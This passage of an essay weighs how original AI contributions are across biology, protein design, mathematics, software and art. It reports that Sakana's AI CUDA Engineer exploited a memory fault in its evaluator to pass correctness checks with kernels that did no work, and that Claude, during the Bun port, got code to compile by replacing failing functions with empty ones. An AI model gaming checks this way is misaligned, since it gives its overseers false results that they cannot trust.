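However, the AI system had received much of the earlier work that led to the answer, including a paper from the same laboratory. *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails* (Alqurainy, Miguel-Romero and colleagues, 2023) had already reported that cf-PICIs make their own capsids and take only tails from phages, and its title contains a good part of the answer. At the time, the researchers thought a cf-PICI could use only the tails of phages in the same cell. The missing step was that it could also use tails from outside the cell.

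On a sceptical reading, Co-Scientist only combined information the team had given it. If cf-PICIs turn up in many species and make everything except their tails, a natural guess is that they use tails from many kinds of phage. Penadés accepts part of this. "Everything was already published, but in different bits," he told New Scientist, adding that the system put the pieces together. The magazine suggests Co-Scientist may have succeeded because it overlooked the supposed limit that had held the researchers back.

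The same facts also support a more generous reading, since many human discoveries consist of joining published facts that nobody had joined before. The 2023 paper was available to every microbiologist, and even the people who wrote it did not see the answer straight away. None of the other AI systems that Penadés's team tried found the answer, and some failed even when given the paper that described it.

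The system made a real inference that other systems couldn't make, but the test made it easier than it would have been for someone starting from scratch. The researchers already knew the answer when they wrote the question and introduction and chose the references, so they left out most of the false leads, even if unintentionally. A single match also doesn't give a success rate. A fairer test would ask the system many questions whose answers were unpublished, with background written by people who didn't know those answers.

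The popular comparison between two days and a decade of work is also misleading, because the researchers spent much of that decade on experiments that showed the idea was true, and Co-Scientist did none. At best the hypothesis was new to Co-Scientist, since the laboratory already had the result. The other four hypotheses may be a better guide to what the system can do, since nobody knew in advance whether they were right. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penades and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of these four opened new lines of research in the laboratories involved.

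### Robin and Kosmos

Unlike Co-Scientist in these projects, Robin also analyses the results of experiments and uses them to decide what to try next. People still carry out the experiments, and the abstract of the *Nature* paper, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it's happening)* (2026), calls the approach "semi-autonomous".

FutureHouse used Robin to look for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. A layer of cells behind the retina swallows and digests worn-out fragments of the light-sensing cells, a process called phagocytosis. Robin searched the literature, proposed looking for drugs that would increase this process, and listed candidates. An early round of tests pointed to Y-27632, a laboratory compound that blocks an enzyme called ROCK. Robin then suggested measuring which genes the compound affected. Robin's analysis found increased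 activity in ABCA1, a gene for a protein that pumps fats out of cells, so ABCA1 could itself be a drug target.

Robin then proposed ripasudil, which also blocks ROCK, and the drug increased phagocytosis in the laboratory. A second compound, KL001, also worked. According to Scripps AI Enablement's *Robin (FutureHouse)*, the system produced all the hypotheses, analyses and figures in the paper's main text. Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, add that the validation included human cells taken directly from tissue, which usually resemble the body's own cells more closely than long-cultured cell lines.

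The claim to novelty is narrow. Nobody had proposed ripasudil for the dry form of the disease, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). But doctors in Japan have prescribed it for glaucoma, another eye disease, since 2014, and researchers had already tested other ROCK blockers in animals with the wet form of macular degeneration. Once Y-27632 had worked, an eye drug that blocks the same enzyme was an obvious next choice. ABCA1 may prove more interesting because it came from new data. Nobody yet knows whether either finding will help patients, because more phagocytosis in a dish does not guarantee better sight.

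A later system from the same group, Kosmos, works for up to 12 hours on a dataset and a research goal, alternating between data analysis and reading papers. It then writes a report in which every statement refers to the code or the paper behind it. Ludovico Mitchener and colleagues, who introduced Kosmos in a 2025 paper, had scientists check 102 statements from its reports. The scientists judged 79.4% of them accurate, but the figure depended heavily on the type of statement:

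| Type of statement | Judged accurate |
|---|---|
| Results of data analysis | 85.5% |
| Claims about the literature | 82.1% |
| Interpretations that combine the two | 57.9% |

A discovery would usually appear in the interpretation. Kosmos may calculate correctly and report a cited paper accurately, yet draw the wrong conclusion from them. The last figure is based on only 19 statements, 11 of which passed, so the true rate could be much higher or lower. The check also measured accuracy, not novelty. Of the seven findings the paper highlights, three reproduced results that human scientists had already reached but Kosmos had not seen. The authors present the other four as new.

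### Proteins made to order

An AI system has more freedom when designing a protein than when choosing from a list of drugs. It might design a binder, a protein that attaches to a particular target protein, as many modern medicines do. The first test is also simpler, because a laboratory can make the binder and measure whether it attaches.

Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (August 2026) reports using two of the company's models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview, to design proteins for 15 targets. Claude decided which part of each target to aim for. It then ran existing open-source programs that generate protein structures, find amino-acid sequences to match, and predict how the protein and its target fit together. After several rounds of improvement, it chose the designs to send for testing. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist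 Bioscience, made the proteins and tested them.

The campaign produced binders against 14 of the 15 targets. Of the 1,320 designs, 354 (about 27%) worked. Anthropic gives 10% to 15% as the usual rate, which would have produced 132 to 198 binders. Mythos Preview reached 26.7% when it worked on all its targets in one session and 35.1% when each target had its own session. Opus 4.8 reached 22.6% in a single session.

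The results varied greatly between targets. For RBX1, a protein that helps cells destroy other proteins, 40% of Mythos Preview's designs worked when it had a separate session for that target, compared with 3.7% in an earlier human competition. Claude's best design also bound more tightly than the competition's winning design. But none of the 90 designs for maltose-binding protein, which has a smooth surface with little to grip, was confirmed to bind. Opus 4.8 succeeded against TNFα, the inflammatory protein that the drug Humira blocks, while the generally stronger Mythos Preview failed, and Anthropic doesn't know why.

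Claude received no scientific guidance once it had started. Before that, people had chosen the targets, written instructions of about 30,000 tokens (the word fragments that LLMs process), and supplied papers on protein design. They had also provided a lot of computing power, with each model allowed up to 12,500 hours on Nvidia H100 chips in the single-session runs. Much of the field's expertise was therefore in the prompt and the design programs from the start.

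This makes the comparison with the usual rate less informative than it looks. Anthropic calculated that rate from a public database of designs that other people had made with different budgets and often for different targets. Most of the 15 targets are also common benchmarks, about which much is already published. To find out how much Claude itself contributed, someone would have to give human designers the same programs, computing time and targets. The binding measurements are more reliable, because outside laboratories made them and Anthropic released the data.

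### New molecules, new methods or faster work

Only the binder campaign produced new molecules. Anthropic required Claude to check that each design was original, which is easy to achieve because even a short protein has 10¹³⁰ possible sequences. Protein designers already make binders for these targets with the same programs, so most of the 354 would probably look like competent but routine work to someone with ordinary skill in the field. The RBX1 design has a better claim to being more than routine because it beat the best entry in an open competition. To become a drug, a binder also has to be safe, stable and able to reach the right part of the body.

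In the leukaemia, liver and eye projects, the systems proposed new uses for known compounds, and in most cases other researchers had come close to proposing the same use. Ars Technica describes the hypotheses from Co-Scientist and Robin as largely straightforward claims that a certain drug will work for a certain disease. LLMs are well suited to making this kind of claim because the evidence is often spread over papers that few people have read together.

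The methods are new mainly in how they organise the work. Co-Scientist's tournament and Robin's loop between data and hypotheses are new ways of using language models. The experiments used established techniques, and the Stanford laboratory itself invented the liver organoids.

The gain in speed is clearer, but easy to overstate. If a team spends two weeks finding a hypothesis and a year testing it, an AI system that cuts the two weeks to two days shortens the whole project by only about 3%. A better success rate can save much more. Raising the rate from 12.5% to 35.1% reduces the number of designs a laboratory has to make to get ten binders from about 80 to fewer than 30.

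These projects have produced far fewer new facts about how living things work than new candidates. The most important is the mechanism by which cf-PICIs cross between species, which people found before AI did. Robin's ABCA1 result is a lead that still needs follow-up. Anthropic's disputed enzyme finding of September 2026 also belongs here because it concerns what a natural protein does.

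## Software engineering and mathematics: new results that a machine can check

AI systems can try far more ideas in mathematics and software than in biology, because a computer can check each one almost at once. Anthropic relied on two outside companies to make and test its 1,320 protein designs, whereas a computer can run 1,320 short programs and check their answers in a couple of minutes. Some of the most important AI results of 2026 came from mathematics and software. A well-known false alarm in 2025 also came from these fields, because an automatic checker tests only what its author thought to test.

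### Propose, run, score and keep the best

In AlphaEvolve, as in FunSearch, an LLM repeatedly rewrites the better programs found so far, and a scoring program, called an evaluator, rates each new version. The user normally supplies the evaluator, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), an account of AlphaEvolve's work on mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve maintains a population of programs, so it can keep a weaker one with an unusual approach long enough to develop it into something better.

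One problem Google DeepMind gave AlphaEvolve was to place 26 circles in a square so that they don't overlap and the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The evaluator, which takes only a few lines of code, checks that every circle is inside the square and that no two overlap, then adds up the radii. A first program might put the circles in a grid. The LLM might then stagger the rows, or add a step that nudges each circle into the free space around it, and the evaluator shows within seconds whether the change helped. AlphaEvolve raised the best known total for a square of side 1 from 2.634 to 2.635. The result is new and easy to confirm, but of interest to few people.

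Cheap checks matter because most attempts fail. If each attempt has a probability p of success, the probability of at least one success in n independent attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, a million attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and three million give 95%. If checking an attempt takes a tenth of a second, 100 processors can check a million in about 17 minutes. A laboratory that ran 100 experiments a week would need about 190 years to run a million.

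In practice the attempts aren't independent, since each score helps the system choose what to change next. FunSearch typically drew millions of samples from its language model. AlphaEvolve uses stronger models and often needs only thousands, so each check can take hours.

A checker that takes little compute to run can still take a lot of work to design. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which followed experts as they used AlphaEvolve, found that the experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would steer it towards valid solutions. In *NOVA*'s terms, this work is human guidance, and an announcement that mentions only the winning program leaves it out.

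### Large jobs with few new ideas

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers release memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so kept causing leaks and crashes. Another language, Rust, rejects many of these mistakes before a program can run. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a model that the company had not yet released.

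He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. After a trial on three files, he ran up to 64 copies of Claude at once. For each file, one copy wrote the translation, two others looked for faults in it, and another made the corrections. The first full attempt to compile the code produced about 16,000 errors, which the copies divided among themselves. They then worked through Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks. Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.

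The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year.

Sumner deliberately left little to discover in the new program. He asked for the same structure and behaviour as before, so that the old tests would still apply and his team would still recognise the code. The organisation of the work was more original. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a note on *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, called it an extremely sophisticated piece of engineering with agents. Much of the credit goes to Sumner, who designed the loops and changed the instructions when something went wrong, such as when Claude got code to compile by replacing the functions that had errors with empty ones.

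The tests also missed some faults. The port introduced 19 known ones, all since fixed, and most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In Zig, a line that asserts a condition runs every time. The Rust equivalent that Claude chose is left out of the version sent to users. In one place that line also carried out a necessary step, so the users' version skipped the step while the developers' own version kept working.

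Two code-breaking records from September 2026 also came from old ideas and a lot of work. RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers whose product is a given large number. The company RSA published a list of such large numbers in 1991 as a challenge, and the largest that anyone had factored by 2020 had 829 bits. On 3 September, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition published a factor of an 862-bit number, RSA-260. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit one. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives both primes, and anyone can confirm the result by multiplying them.

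Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on graphics processors (GPUs). According to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, the computation then took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. That is an average of roughly 1,100 GPUs running at once. Technews's (2026) Japanese summary of Weis's account, *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話*, notes that the mathematical method, the general number field sieve, stayed the same. The RSA-2048 keys in common use remain out of reach of this approach.

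Nobody knew these primes before, so the results are new as well as true. But they are hardly more than routine. Emmanuel Thomé, who worked on the 2020 record, said that RSA-260 should take about three times as much computing as that record did and was "certainly feasible". Nobody can tell from the primes alone how they were found, and reports differ. Hall, in *What’s the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*, reported the day after Lu's post that Lu had seemingly used no AI. A news item by kjfriedo on the Czech site Root.cz, *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, credits GPUs and AI agents with helping to set the record.

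### New algorithms

AlphaEvolve's best-known algorithm multiplies two 4×4 matrices, which are square grids of numbers. The method taught in school uses four multiplications for each of the 16 entries in the answer, or 64 in total. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 grid of 2×2 blocks, so using Strassen's method to multiply the grids, and again to multiply the blocks, takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48. Such a method is a list of products and instructions for adding them up, and a computer can prove it correct by comparing 4,096 coefficients with their required values.

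Shmuel Winograd had already published a method with 48 multiplications in 1968, and Abraham Waksman reduced the number to 46 in 1970. Both methods require a × b to equal b × a, which is true of ordinary numbers but not of matrices, so neither works when someone divides a large matrix into blocks and treats each block as a number. Strassen's method does work on blocks. In 2022, AlphaTensor, an earlier Google DeepMind system, found a method that also works on blocks and needs 47 multiplications, but it is valid only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

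AlphaEvolve's method was the first to use fewer than 49 multiplications in ordinary arithmetic and still work on matrices split into blocks. It used complex numbers, which involve the square root of −1, even when the matrices contained none. Within weeks, the mathematicians Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic published a version without complex numbers.

The saving grows with the size of the matrix. For two 4,096×4,096 matrices, using the method at all six levels of division takes about 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's. Real programs may not run faster, because the method needs extra additions and moves a lot of data. Theorists already had methods that use fewer multiplications on extremely large matrices, though nobody uses them in practice. The discovery is therefore narrow, but it is more than routine, since specialists had tried to improve on Strassen's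 49 multiplications for more than half a century.

Google DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on about 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on roughly 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. The company also used it on its own systems for data-centre scheduling, circuit design and faster matrix multiplication code, according to *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of scientific agents. The scheduling rule it found frees up an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide.

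Other developers have since built similar systems. The open-source program in *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmark problems. Unlike AlphaEvolve's developers, its developers already knew what scores were possible. Even so, their results suggest that much of the performance comes from the loop itself, and that the loop doesn't depend on Google's private models.

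ERA, another Google system, writes software for analysing scientific data. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues describe it in a 2026 *Nature* paper, *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*. An LLM rewrites a program to raise its score on a benchmark, and a search procedure selects which version to build on next, going back to an older one when progress stalls. Scientists can also give ERA descriptions of methods from published papers.

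In one test, ERA had to combine measurements of individual cells from different laboratories without mistaking differences between laboratories for differences between cells. It produced 40 methods that scored higher than the best human entry on a public leaderboard. The top method joined two existing techniques, one that corrects the measurements and one that links similar cells from different batches. The team also had ERA combine 11 methods in all 55 possible pairs, and 24 of the hybrids did better than both of their source methods. In epidemiology, ERA wrote 14 models that predicted past COVID-19 hospital admissions better than the combined forecast of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

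These are mostly new combinations. The evidence for them is also weaker than for AlphaEvolve's matrix method, which is correct for every pair of 4×4 matrices. A high leaderboard score shows only that a program works well on that leaderboard's data, so a scientist with different data would have to test it again.

### Speed-ups that came from the scoring

In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used a similar loop to write kernels, small programs that do arithmetic on Nvidia's chips. Sakana reported that its kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the standard ones in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Within a day or so, people who had downloaded the code found serious faults. One kernel with a supposed 150-fold speed-up was about three times slower than the standard version.

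Sakana then acknowledged that the system had exploited a memory-handling fault in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. The system had also found other loopholes in the benchmark tasks. A memory fault of this kind can occur when the evaluator calculates the right answer, releases the memory that holds it, and the candidate kernel then receives the same memory for its output. If the kernel does nothing, the right answer is still there, so the kernel passes after running for almost no time.

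The more attempts a system makes, the more harm a rare fault in the checker can do. If one candidate in a million is a real improvement and one in 100,000 is worthless but passes the checker, a million attempts will produce about one real improvement and ten false ones. The false ones may well score highest, because a program that skips the work runs very fast, and the system will build its next round of candidates from them.

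An experienced programmer had reason from the start to doubt a hundredfold speedup, because the standard kernels for large matrix multiplications already use so much of a chip's capacity that they leave no room for one. Developers can also test the winning programs on new inputs, in separate memory, with an evaluator that the system has had no chance to exploit. Sakana strengthened its evaluator after the faults were discovered.

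### Why software seems less inventive

AlphaEvolve's algorithms show that AI can produce new results in software, yet few people think of programming as a field where AI makes discoveries. The Bun port suggests that this isn't because AI contributes less to programming, at least when contribution is measured by the amount of work. Claude did in 11 days what Sumner thought would take three engineers a year.

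Another possibility is that programmers are harder to impress because they use the results themselves and recognise familiar techniques. Most people who read about a bacterial enzyme can't do this. Expertise probably has some effect, but it doesn't always make people dismissive. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, greeted an AI proof with excitement even though it relied on tools Morrison had helped to invent.

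The purpose of the work seems to explain more. Someone who orders a booking system usually wants it to work like other booking systems. Originality can be a fault, because unusual code is harder to test and maintain. When people ask for a better algorithm and supply a way to score it, similar models produce new algorithms. These tend to end up inside a product or a data centre where few people see them, as Google's scheduling rule has. A fairer test of the role of expertise would show the same AI-written programs to programmers and to outsiders and compare what each group considered new. Computer scientists have rated AI research ideas for novelty, but those were proposals, not finished programs.

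### The Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which many mathematicians considered the most important unsolved problem in their subject. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which starts from the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and which mathematicians extend to almost all complex numbers s. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis states that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly ½.

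This has consequences for the prime numbers, which thin out irregularly as numbers get larger. A standard formula, the logarithmic integral, estimates how many primes there are below any number x. If the hypothesis is true, then for every x above 2,656 the estimate is wrong by less than

√x · ln(x) / 8π

There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion. The estimate is too high by 38,263, which is within the formula's error bound of about 1.1 million. Previously, people could confirm the bound only for the values of x they had computed, but the proof extends it to every value of x.

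Alpöge released the Riemann proof in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. A small program at the core of Lean, called the kernel, accepts a proof only if each step follows from the definitions, axioms and earlier results. The proof is about 17 million lines long, likely more than all the Lean code that people have ever written, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The day after its release, independent mathematicians reported that several proof checkers had accepted it.

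A checker of this kind is much harder to fool than Sakana's evaluator. But experts still have to confirm that the theorem in Lean is the one they have in mind, as Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. If someone defined "prime" wrongly, Lean could accept a flawless proof of a different statement. The hypothesis takes only a few lines to state, so experts can check those lines and the definitions behind them without reading the other 17 million. Two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the result as a proof of the classical hypothesis.

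Alpöge and Claude both contributed ideas. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) draws on Alpöge's account. He says he started the search in an easier setting, then moved it to another where he saw a chance to combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

### Exotic spheres in four dimensions

Two weeks later, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Topologists regard two spaces as the same if someone could bend and stretch one into the other without tearing it. A stricter standard, smooth equivalence, also forbids creases. The conjecture was that any smooth four-dimensional space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere by the looser standard also matches it by the stricter one.

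Mathematicians had already settled the related questions. Stephen Smale proved the looser version for five or more dimensions in 1961, Michael Freedman proved it for four in 1982, and Grigori Perelman proved it for three in 2002 and 2003. Mathematicians also knew of "exotic" spheres, which pass the looser test but fail the stricter one, in seven dimensions and in many higher ones. Whether they exist in four dimensions remained an open question until OpenAI's model constructed some.

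To show that two spaces differ, mathematicians look for an invariant, a quantity that is the same for any two smoothly equivalent spaces. If a candidate and the ordinary sphere give different values, the candidate is exotic. The hard part is finding an invariant sensitive enough to detect the difference and simple enough to calculate. OpenAI's six papers do this in two ways, according to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026). One uses monopoles, which are solutions to equations that came from physics. The other uses "lasagna modules", which Morrison, Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich had defined to study four-dimensional spaces.

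The monopole proof exists in Lean. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) notes that the Lean proof covers a single counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture, while the papers show that there are infinitely many. Morrison, who joked that the lasagna proof might be nonsense until it is in Lean too, has started a public project to put it there.

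### More than recombination?

The two proofs are the strongest evidence against the common sceptical argument that an LLM can only recombine what was in its training text. Neither model can have copied its answer, because no proof of the Riemann hypothesis and no exotic four-dimensional sphere existed to copy. Eisele mentions that a research version of Claude also separated VP from VNP in November, which settles an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem.

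A sceptic could still call these proofs combinations of ideas, since Alpöge describes bringing two ideas together and the lasagna proof applied a tool that people had made for problems of this kind. Mathematicians had known most of the published ideas for years but had not managed to combine them into a proof. If combining ideas can settle a question that was open for 167 years, we learn little about its limits by calling it "only" recombination.

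It is harder to tell whether AI has produced a fundamentally new concept, which Boden would call transformation. The Riemann proof may contain one, but nobody has been able to read the argument to find out. Romero (2026) recounts in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge tried to turn the code into ordinary mathematical prose and ended up with more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop".

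### What a checked proof leaves open

The length of the Riemann proof also affects its importance. Mathematicians value a proof partly for what it establishes, and this one is extremely useful in that respect because many published theorems in number theory assume the hypothesis and no longer have to. Mathematicians also value a proof for ideas they can use on other problems, but they will get few of those from this one until someone finds a shorter version. Lean doesn't measure either kind of value, since its kernel checks a proof that 2 + 2 = 4 by the same rules.

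Lean also cannot be used to check whether a proof is already in the literature. OpenAI was embarrassed in October 2025 when its staff announced solutions to Erdős problems and it emerged that mathematicians had published those solutions long before.

A more bitter argument over credit arose in September 2026, about another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. The problem asks whether three-dimensional solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, always stay smooth or can break down. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked on it with Alpöge for almost a year, according to Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). They used Claude and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, extensively, and had a breakthrough on 15 August.

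OpenAI says it heard rumours on 1 September that two of the prize problems had been solved. It then used agents running an unreleased model to work on all the open problems. The agents resolved the Navier–Stokes problem on 5 September, after about 88 hours, and another model then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and verify it. By 8 September OpenAI had announced its result, and Buckmaster and Alpöge had hurriedly published theirs.

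One of Buckmaster's two complaints was about timing. He says OpenAI eventually agreed that it had sent its first prompt only after information about his work had reached the company. OpenAI's account is consistent with this, since the company describes the rumours as an inspiration. Even a bare rumour helps a competitor by suggesting that the problem is within reach and worth a great deal of computing, though it doesn't supply a proof.

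The other complaint is more serious. Buckmaster and Alpöge had been putting all their drafts into Codex, and he asked whether OpenAI's model had been trained on those sessions or had access to them. He was told the model did not look up user data, but when he asked again about training, he says, he got no answer. Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* that OpenAI denies any ties to other research.

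If the model learned from the drafts, much of the credit for OpenAI's proof belongs to Buckmaster and Alpöge. If it didn't, the two groups reached their results separately, although one of them knew that the other had probably succeeded. The Lean file would be the same in both cases, so evidence about credit has to come from other sources, such as records of the model's training data, the dates of the prompts, and a close comparison of the two arguments.

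OpenAI offered to wait until Buckmaster had published, or to let him write a paper about its result. It would not accept Alpöge as a co-author because he worked for a competitor, a business reason unrelated to who had contributed which ideas. On 20 November, the day Alpöge announced the Riemann proof, he and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem than OpenAI's.

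## Art and writing: originality without a test of truth

No program can check a poem the way Lean checks a proof. People can still ask whether a poem or a picture is new, but they also ask whether it is good rather than whether it is true, and the answer depends on the audience. *How Good Is the Machine at the Imitation Game?* recounts that Jason Michael Allen won a digital art prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022 with an image made in Midjourney. The prize is evidence that the judges liked the picture, but not of how original it was.

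Almost every picture differs from all earlier ones in some detail, so a yes-or-no test of novelty would pass nearly everything. Researchers instead measure how far a work is from earlier works. They use an embedding model, a program that turns a text or picture into a long list of numbers and gives similar items similar lists. If a and b are two such lists, the cosine distance between them is

distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

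where a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers and |a| is the length of a, treated as an arrow. With lists of only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) are 1 − 24/25 = 0.04 apart, so they are very similar, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) are 1 apart. The formula takes no account of quality. A picture of a lobster ironing a cathedral would probably get a high score whether or not anyone wanted to look at it.

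### Four million pictures

In *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art* (2024), Zhou and Lee used this method on more than four million works from a large art-sharing site. They identified about 5,800 artists who had started using text-to-image tools, which make a picture from a written description, and compared them with artists who had not.

To measure content novelty, or how new the subject matter was, they had one program write a caption for each picture and another turn the caption into an embedding. Their baseline was the work posted before April 2022, when hardly anyone on the site used these tools. They measured the distance from each of the next month's pictures to every picture in the baseline, added that month's pictures to the baseline, and repeated the process for each following month. For visual novelty, they made embeddings from the images themselves,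 which capture style better than captions do.

Artists who adopted AI posted about seven extra pictures in the first month and 15 in the second, and their output then levelled off above where it had started. After six months, about 3% of views led to a "favourite", up from 2%. The average content novelty of their work fell compared with that of other artists. Their most novel content became more novel, but this rise was only marginally significant. Visual novelty fell both on average and at its peak.

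Making more pictures can raise peak originality while lowering the average. Suppose an artist posts ten pictures a month, each with a 1% chance of being highly original. The chance of at least one highly original picture is about 10%. If the artist switches to AI and posts 20 pictures a month with less care, each with a 0.8% chance, the chance of at least one rises to about 15%.

A follow-up suggests this is roughly what happened. Zhou, Lee and Gu (2025), in *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, studied 31,076 artists from August 2021 to December 2023. They treated each work's subject as a point in space and drew the tightest boundary around all the points, like a rubber band stretched around pins on a board. They counted works at the corners as historically creative in Boden's sense, although they compared them only with other work on that site.

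After Midjourney appeared, AI users produced on average about 2.2% more of these corner works than similar artists who didn't use AI. The researchers estimated that if both groups had made the same number of pictures, AI users would have produced about 2.1% fewer. They found no sign that AI improved an artist's chance of finding a new idea in any one picture.

### Better stories that are more alike

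Experiments can separate the effect of AI from the effect of who chooses to use it. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people, who were not selected for writing skill, to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. The researchers randomly assigned the writers to get no help, one optional story idea from GPT-4, or up to five. Each idea was three sentences long, and the writers could not copy and paste it.

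Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered help. They scored novelty by how novel, original and rare a story seemed. They scored usefulness, the other half of the usual definition of creativity, by how suitable the story was for its readers and how likely it was to become a published book.

| Help offered | Novelty, compared with no help | Usefulness, compared with no help |
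|---|---|---|
| One AI idea | +5.4% | +3.7% |
| Up to five AI ideas | +8.1% | +9.0% |

Readers also found stories by writers offered AI ideas more enjoyable and more likely to contain a twist, though no funnier. Nearly all the benefit went to writers who had scored low on a short creativity test. When they had five ideas available, their stories were about as good as those of the most creative writers, who gained almost nothing.

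However, the stories in both AI groups were more like one another than the unaided stories were. When writers were offered one idea, average similarity rose by about 11% of the full range found among unaided stories. The writers had stayed close to the ideas they were given, which were all generated by one model from a single fixed prompt per topic. The raters could hardly have noticed the similarity, because each read only two stories per topic, so a repeated plot could still seem original to them.

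The design probably exaggerated the effect, since the writers could not change the request or discuss the idea with the model. A later experiment, *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, varied how much of the creative work AI did. Stories combined more genres as the AI's share grew, from 3.45 per story without AI to 4.07 when it did the most. But as in the earlier experiment, the writers as a group moved towards familiar material, drawing less on personal experience and more on popular genres such as fantasy, crime and science fiction.

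### Do all models give the same answer?

If models from different companies have the same habits, switching between them will not restore the variety. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models, 50 times each. They compared the answers by cosine similarity, on which identical answers score 1. One model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases to advertise a phone case. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most compared it to a river, and a smaller group to a weaver.

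Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated requests as a reference point, and such answers naturally have little in common. But two metaphors about time will be fairly similar whatever they compare it to, because both are short and about time. Schaeffer and colleagues found that even when two answers to the same request contained different ideas, their similarity was above 0.8 in 20% to 32% of cases. The pairs in Jiang and colleagues' study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains.

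Their own test used 15 newer models, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared time to a river. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so the example makes the problem look worse than it usually is. They also found that changing the prompt reliably produced more varied answers. Neither study asked people for metaphors, so we can't tell how much less varied the models' answers are than people's. People might overuse the river too, since it is a very old comparison.

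This sameness may explain part of the impression that AI is less inventive in art than in biology. People see hundreds of AI pictures and pieces of writing, so they notice the repetition, but they read about enzyme discoveries in the news one at a time. AI papers also cover a narrower range of topics than other papers, but few people outside science read enough of them to notice.

### Where trained and untrained judges disagree

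In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked trained writers and general readers to judge the same AI writing. Twenty-eight writers, nearly all from US master's programmes in creative writing, and three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) each wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. The writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared the passages in pairs, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work.

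At first, the models were given only instructions and examples. The trained readers strongly preferred the human passages, choosing them in 82.7% of cases according to a companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026). General readers chose the AI passage as better written 50% to 62% of the time, depending on the model.

The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT by training it further on the complete works of one author at a time. After this, both groups preferred the AI passages. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that trained readers had a 58% chance of choosing the AI passage for quality, and general readers a 70% chance.

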